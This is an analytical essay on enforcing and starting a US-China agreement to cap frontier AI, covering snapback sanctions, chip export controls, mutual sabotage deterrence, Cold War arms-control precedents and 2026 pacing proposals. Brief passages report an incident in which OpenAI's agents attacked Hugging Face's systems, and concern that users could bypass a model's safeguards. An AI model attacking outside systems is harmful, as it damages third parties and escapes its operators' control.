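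Trump tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected that a country outside the deal had no right to use it, and the attempt failed. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, started the 30-day countdown to restoring sanctions on 28 August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

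The mechanism worked within 30 days once the Europeans triggered it, but they waited six years to do so. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, and the Europeans acted seven weeks before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. Restoring every sanction at once was too large a penalty for the early violations, and it would have left the Europeans unable to use the threat again.

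A snapback between two permanent members of the UN Security Council would have a different weakness, because either could end the agreement alone by accusing the other and vetoing the resolution to keep the penalty suspended. This was tolerable in the Iran deal because Iran had no such power over its accusers. An AI agreement would need someone else to trigger the snapback, perhaps a panel of inspectors from several countries, and a rule for cases where the accuser has already left the agreement.

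Countries also have to be willing to reimpose the penalty. Few would cut off trade with the United States or China because of a Security Council resolution. But if the United States had relaxed its chip controls as part of a deal, it could restore them without anyone's help. China could do the same with its controls on rare earths. Such penalties would depend much less on other countries' willingness to confront either power.

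### Trading a threat for a limit

The chip controls could also put pressure on Beijing before there is an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, and to use that threat to get a deal in which both countries slow down.

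Washington could limit China's compute by blocking its access to chips, chipmaking machines or remote use of foreign data centres. On the earlier estimates, China has a little under 4 million H100-equivalents. If its total grew as fast as the world's, it would have between 9 and 10 million a year later. If it could add only Huawei's chips, it would have a little over 4 million. A complete cut-off could therefore leave China after a year with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had, but it would not take away any compute China already has.

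Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, say that the United States can't keep chip-making machines from China without its partners. China's own versions of an important machine for printing circuits are not yet ready for production, but Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, says that servicing work by American and allied companies is speeding up their development. Chiu thinks existing American rules allow Washington to respond.

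As Pauly's work on coercion suggests, severe pressure will fail if Beijing expects it to continue whatever China does. Let *H* be the harm from throttling, *x* the chance of it if China refuses a cap, and *y* the chance of it if China accepts. If accepting the cap costs China *K*, it should accept only when

*K* < (*x* − *y*)*H*.

Suppose *H* is 100, *K* is 40 and *x* is 90 per cent. If China sees a 20 per cent chance (*y*) that Washington will throttle it anyway, the threat is worth 70, which is more than *K*, and China should accept. If *y* is 60 per cent, the threat is worth only 30 and China should refuse. Convincing China that Washington is ruthless can raise *y* as well as *x*.

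Washington's record makes *y* look high. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal on chips that Washington could revoke their access, restore it and revoke it again. It notes that China set up a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, long before Washington loosened its rules in January 2026. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as a choice between deals with China and strict enforcement, but said a middle path was more likely. A middle path could be the worst basis for this bargain, because leaks would weaken the threat and sudden tightening would weaken the assurance.

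The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more sceptical of any bargain. It estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and argues that fear of falling further behind drives China's AI policy more than fear of terrorists with dangerous models does. If so, Beijing would take throttling seriously, but it would also have a strong motive to break a cap that kept it behind.

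Beijing may also doubt that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, points out that American AI leaders often say China forces them to race, though they seem to put the most pressure on one another. Washington could make the exchange credible by relaxing specific controls on fixed dates as both countries' inspectors confirmed that the cap was working. The relaxation should go ahead unless officials published a reason to stop it.

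China can also restrict exports, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that it has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths, and the following month Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. Such restrictions give Beijing a fast way to hurt American manufacturers, though less direct power over American training runs.

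### Mutual sabotage

Governments might also stop each other's projects by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that if a country tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would be provoked to sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could stop anyone from trying. They say they are describing deterrence, not calling for attacks.

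Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, using the United States as the country in the lead.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
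3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He also puts this at about 60 per cent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figure is only as reliable as Delaney's guesses. He treats the premises as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

There are good reasons to doubt each premise. Nuclear weapons might protect China even from a rival with superintelligent AI, and Beijing might hope to catch up by stealing or copying American models. Attacks on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Washington might think China was bluffing, or move its data centres underground and carry on.

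Critics also point out that there is no clear moment to act. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too, and that a government could start with small attacks to show where it drew the line. A written cap would help, because both sides would know in advance which runs were forbidden. Article XII of the MIRI draft therefore combines the cap with something close to mutual sabotage.

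*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's AI work and disrupt it. Its precedents are the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of those targets could retaliate on anything like the scale the United States or China could. The cyberattacks on Iran, despite their fame, destroyed only about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

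*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centres became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks. To avoid this, a government that relied on mutual sabotage might leave its laboratories somewhat vulnerable and build them away from towns. Delaney lists both as policies that would follow. But a vulnerable laboratory would also be easier for criminals and spies to steal from, and few legislators would vote to keep one that way.

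Unlike the other penalties, sabotage can delay the forbidden project itself without the violator's consent. But nobody knows whether it would work equally well on both powers. The United States publishes more about its data centres, which makes them easier to find, while China has fewer chips and would take longer to replace any it lost. A deal that relied on sabotage for enforcement would also preserve the danger of a first strike by a frightened rival, which Patell and Guest want American assurances to reduce.

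### Countries that make the chips

The makers of advanced chips could stop either power from getting more of them. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory. In theory, Taiwan has more influence over the United States than over China, because American companies buy most of its AI chips.

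If American compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the country will add the equivalent of about 40 million H100 chips over the next year to the 27 million it has. A cut-off that blocked most of those new chips would slow American developers badly, though they could still break a cap with the chips they already own. China would lose less from a new cut-off, because export controls already deny it many of the best chips and chipmaking machines.

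But Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and would be very unlikely to cut it off to enforce Beijing's rights. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would also resist giving it an official role. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's principles and admits inspectors without being a member. That would help count chips, but it wouldn't make Taiwan a neutral enforcer.

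China can respond by cutting off supplies, as it did in a recent dispute with the Netherlands. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports of chips from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. Nexperia makes simple chips rather than AI chips, but a supplier state still gave way after only seven weeks.

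### Middle powers and the European Union

A larger group of countries would be harder to intimidate, and pressure from such a group has worked against the United States at least once. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, including oranges from Florida, an important state in the coming election. Bush lifted the tariffs that December.

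The case is encouraging, but the tariffs lasted 21 months, and they mattered much less to Bush than a decisive advantage in AI would matter to a president. Japan, Britain, Canada, India and the European Union could threaten similar measures against whichever power broke an AI cap. They would probably find the threat hard to sustain, because Washington or Beijing could offer each of them a separate deal. If success required all five to hold firm, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the coalition would succeed about a third of the time.

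These countries also increasingly depend on American AI. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and within three days it was offline. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that a private letter from the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to the model, apparently out of concern that users could bypass its safeguards. The episode shows that Washington can stop an American developer within days, and that it could punish Canada or Britain just as quickly for joining a coalition against it.

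The European Union's AI Act already applies to American and Chinese companies, because it covers any provider that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the provider is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU also extends its whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act, as Scher and colleagues note.

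European regulators have acted against companies from both countries. In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority used data-protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service four weeks later after making changes. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek two days after asking it for information. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

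The two answers suggest that European pressure works on companies with a lot to lose in Europe. OpenAI changed its product to keep its Italian customers. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, a fine under the AI Act could reach $3 billion, and losing the European market could cost far more. A Chinese developer that earns little in Europe and gives its model away for download has much less to lose, and Europeans could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

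Neither power's government would face a fine under the EU's AI Act, which exempts models used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, as well as research before a model reaches the market. The EU could punish a company that broke a cap and then sold the resulting model in Europe, but the Act would not cover a secret training run at an American or Chinese military site.

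## Taking the first steps without an agreement

The EU's fines, like most penalties for breaking a limit, would matter only once a limit existed, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants to be the first to accept one. On 8 September 2026 Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Beijing could say the same about the Americans. Either government could still take a useful step alone and see how the other responded.

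### Osgood's small steps

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to take the first steps without an agreement, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces that it will take a series of small conciliatory steps. It names the first step and the date, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing. It then acts on that date even if the other side has promised nothing. Each step must be visible from outside, and none may weaken the country's ability to retaliate against an attack.

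If the other side doesn't respond, the first side continues for a while. If the other side responds, the steps get larger. If it tries to exploit them, the first side takes back about as much as it lost and leaves the offer open.

In 1978 the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory studies and found broad support for Osgood's rules, though most of these studies were games between students with little to lose. The best-known real case is from June 1963, when Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Eight weeks later the American, Soviet and British governments signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all of them, so the treaty can't be attributed to Kennedy's announcement alone.

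### How large the first step has to be

Small steps are safe, but they do little to reassure a rival because an aggressive government could take them too. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000), a concession changes a rival's mind only if it is large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, yet small enough that a trustworthy state could survive being betrayed.

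In a simplified version of his game, two governments decide at the same moment whether to restrain a certain share of their AI programmes. Each sees what the other did, and then they decide about the rest. If either refused the first step, both race from then on.

Over the whole programme, each government gets 3 from mutual restraint, 1 from a race, and −1 from holding back while the other races. Racing while the other holds back gives an untrustworthy government 5 but a trustworthy one only 2, so a trustworthy government prefers mutual restraint. Each government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy, and expects only a trustworthy one to take the first step.

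Suppose the first step covers 60 per cent of the programme. An untrustworthy government could take that step and cheat on the remaining 40 per cent. Against a trustworthy rival it would get 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and against an untrustworthy one 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, for an average of 1.8. If it refused the first step and raced at once, it would average 2.2, so it refuses.

| Share covered by the first step | Trustworthy government: takes it / refuses | Untrustworthy government: takes it / refuses | Who takes it |
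|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.8 / 1.1 | 2.6 / 1.4 | Both, so the step reveals nothing |
| 60 per cent | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 2.2 | Only the trustworthy one |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 / 1.45 | 1.2 / 2.8 | Neither |

Unlike a sunk cost, a large first step leaves an untrustworthy government less to cheat on.

If *p* is the chance that the other side is trustworthy, the share *s* has to satisfy

2*p*/(1 + 2*p*) ≤ *s* ≤ 2*p*/(2 − *p*).

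With *p* at 50 per cent, that means a share between 50 and 67 per cent. When *p* is below a third, no share works, because any step large enough to be convincing is too dangerous. Making betrayal less harmful helps. If a country that held back while the other raced got 0 instead of −1, the range would widen to between 57 and 100 per cent, and some step would work as long as *p* was at least 20 per cent.

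The numbers are invented, and moving first is riskier for a government than moving at the same time as its rival. But the example shows why Osgood's method can disappoint. A long exchange of 20 per cent gestures might make relations friendlier without either side learning what kind of government it was dealing with.

### Who disarms first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would be able to inspect any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after this system was working.

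Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council.

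Records released later show that the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and spies had given Soviet scientists the American plutonium design. They started their first reactor five days before the vote and tested a bomb in August 1949.

Neither country took a unilateral step in 1946, so that year's negotiations can't show whether one would have worked. The United States could probably have stopped making bombs for a year without much danger, since the Soviet Union was three years from its first test. Instead, it tested two bombs at Bikini that July, in the middle of the negotiations. But the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, so an American pause might only have revealed his intentions sooner.

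An AI cap could get stuck in the same way if Washington wants inspectors in Chinese data centres before it relaxes any chip controls, and Beijing wants the controls relaxed first.

### A step that was safe but unconvincing

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons were of little extra use to a country with nuclear missiles, and that developing them might show poorer countries how to make a cheap and deadly weapon.

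The Soviet Union seemed to respond, dropping its demand in March 1971 that any treaty also cover chemical weapons and signing the Biological Weapons Convention a year later. It then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

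Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. American intelligence may have encouraged their doubts. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, it used double agents to make Moscow think a secret American programme was continuing.

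Nixon's step passed one of Kydd's tests, because the United States could survive betrayal. It did poorly on the other, because giving up weapons that his own advisers considered nearly useless revealed little about American intentions. The Soviet signature was an even weaker signal, because a treaty without inspections let Moscow sign and go on cheating. A Soviet offer to open a laboratory to inspectors would have been much harder to fake.

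### Eight days in 1991

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, US officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons, which were scattered across several republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad and destroy them. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to do the same.

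Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a similar list. All the Soviet tactical weapons were in Russia by May 1992, and the American withdrawals were complete by July. The treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

The two governments could act this fast because they left out verification. They did not exchange figures or admit inspectors, so nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it destroyed. American officials have said since the 2000s that Russia did not keep all its promises. Estimates of its current tactical weapons range from 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 200 for the United States, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was putting some in Belarus.

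The withdrawals were still a success. They took thousands of weapons out of the field at a dangerous moment, and both countries kept enough long-range missiles to stay safe if the other cheated. But both leaders already wanted to be rid of most of these weapons, and Gorbachev was as worried as Bush about losing control of them. Neither government wants to be rid of its best AI models. The nearest parallel would be a practice both might gladly give up, such as connecting experimental models to the open internet.

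### What Washington might do first

Four recent proposals suggest what the United States could do without waiting for a deal. They are the Center for American Progress report; *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment; *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), from the Brookings Institution; and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr), written for a RAND project.

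| Proposal | What Washington would do first | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, safety in parallel | Improve its own safeguards and share some ways of testing for dangerous abilities | Chinese officials show that they understand a risk and have worked on it |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, dialogue without negotiation | Send senior officials and technical experts to exchange methods on a short list of risks | China sends real experts too and keeps up regular exchanges |
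| Center for American Progress, exploring a slower frontier | Brief China on a serious American incident, then ask whether it is open to pacing | A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on pacing |
| Mazarr, restraint and resilience | Pledge not to attack China's AI projects, and make American systems harder to damage | A matching pledge, though he names no test of its sincerity |

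Sheehan expects each country to make its AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. This largely removes the question of who goes first. As a rule of thumb, he thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. He expects the talks to build confidence that Beijing understands the danger, but not trust in its intentions.

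MacCarthy and Schonander also want no step to depend on a concession from the other side. They think the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They worry that sending Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could make the dialogue too political, whereas Asia Society saw his involvement as a sign that Chinese negotiators could deliver on their commitments. A delegation that included both Cai and good engineers might address both views.

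These two proposals are very safe, but in Kydd's terms they are 20 per cent steps. An exchange of methods could show that Chinese testers know what to look for, but not that Beijing would hold back a model that failed the tests.

The Center for American Progress wants to go further, with a briefing that would cover the incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because admitting a failure is embarrassing, it is a better signal than a speech, although much of this failure was already public. The report also recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, and argues that America might gain by doing so alone, because Chinese models could then become safer. Publication is therefore a good first step even if Beijing never responds. But if America benefits anyway, publishing shows little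 about its willingness to make sacrifices.

Beijing may want a specific first step from Washington. A post from China's state broadcaster said the United States must first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met much of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. Chinese officials might reply that these are actions by individual states, and that the federal government has kept secret its framework for reviewing new models.

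Mazarr's pledge not to attack would be easy to make and easy to break, as he partly concedes. The resilience measures in his plan may be more valuable. Better-protected power grids and networks would reduce the harm from betrayal. In the numerical example, reducing that harm allowed larger first steps and made them possible with less trust. But he also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that nobody could destroy them in a surprise attack. Inspectors would struggle to count scattered, concealed data centres, so this part of the plan could make a later cap harder to verify.

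The proposals also depend on how much time there is. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, which would leave time for gradual steps. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating at home first and extending the rules abroad later. It argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, China would find it harder to exploit an American pause than it might seem, though Chinese laboratories also do plenty of original work.

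### The slowdown the companies called for

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the biggest American AI companies offered something closer to a first step that involved sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps.

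1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to agree with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. This limit matches Kydd's rule that a concession must be small enough for the side making it to survive betrayal.

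Beijing did not see a concession, because in the same essay Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took his request as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang had a point, because it is hard for a country to recognise restraint when it comes with a demand to weaken that country.

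American doubts were mostly about motives and enforcement. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were trying to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

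*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) raises practical objections that are harder to answer. The companies had not agreed whether "paced" development meant limiting abilities, computing power or something else. The tools for checking it were immature, one defector could undo most of the benefit, and competition law might be an obstacle. But Singer thought Beijing's rejection might soften once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

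Trump opposed a slowdown the next day (观察者网, 2026, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, a Chinese news report). On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

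Anthropic then slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning.

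A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a race where, as Amodei says, the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. It at least answers Sacks's dare, but it is a weak signal to China. If China is about eight months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations estimated, six weeks is less than a fifth of the lead, and only one company gave it up. Amodei also said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, so Beijing has no particular reason to read the delay as an offer. He still supports "holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

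### Reading the reply

If Washington takes a first step, Chinese officials might respond ambiguously. American opponents of the step would then call the reply a trick, while supporters would call it a breakthrough. It would help to decide in advance how to interpret each kind of reply.

| American step | A convincing answer | A sign of exploitation | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Beijing on a serious incident | China reports one that Washington didn't know about | The same technique turns up in Chinese cyberattacks | Polite questions |
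| Publish safety methods | Chinese developers use them and publish their own, including failures | They adopt only what makes models more capable | Silence |
| Pause large training runs | China delays a comparable run and lets outsiders confirm it | China brings large runs forward or hides them | A Chinese delay caused by a lack of chips |
| Pledge not to sabotage AI projects | A matching pledge, and fewer break-ins at American data centres | More break-ins, or hidden access left in control systems | A matching pledge alone |

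Chinese responses to an American first step are most convincing when they require Beijing to give something up and outsiders can observe them. Before taking the step, Washington should also write down what it expects China to do anyway. If a Chinese company had already planned to spend the winter fixing its data centres, a lull in its work that winter wouldn't be a response to an American pause.

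A request for chips is harder to interpret. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety work for looser export controls. That makes sense for an exchange of testing methods, which China should want anyway. But a cap on training runs would affect the balance of power, so Beijing has good reason to ask about chips before accepting one. A better test is whether Beijing offers anything in return that inspectors could check.

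Osgood's rule for exploitation also needs adapting to AI. A country can send a withdrawn warhead back to its base, but an American developer that ends a six-week pause can't recover the six weeks and can only refuse to pause again. Pauses should therefore be short, with a published review date, and each extension should depend on what China has done by then. Published research can't be taken back either, so before the first exchange, officials should decide what is safe to share.

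If one country limits itself first, the other may only pretend to reciprocate, and some of this cheating will go undetected for a long time. A defector revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Until inspectors can verify that China is reciprocating, Washington should take only steps that would still be acceptable if China were not.
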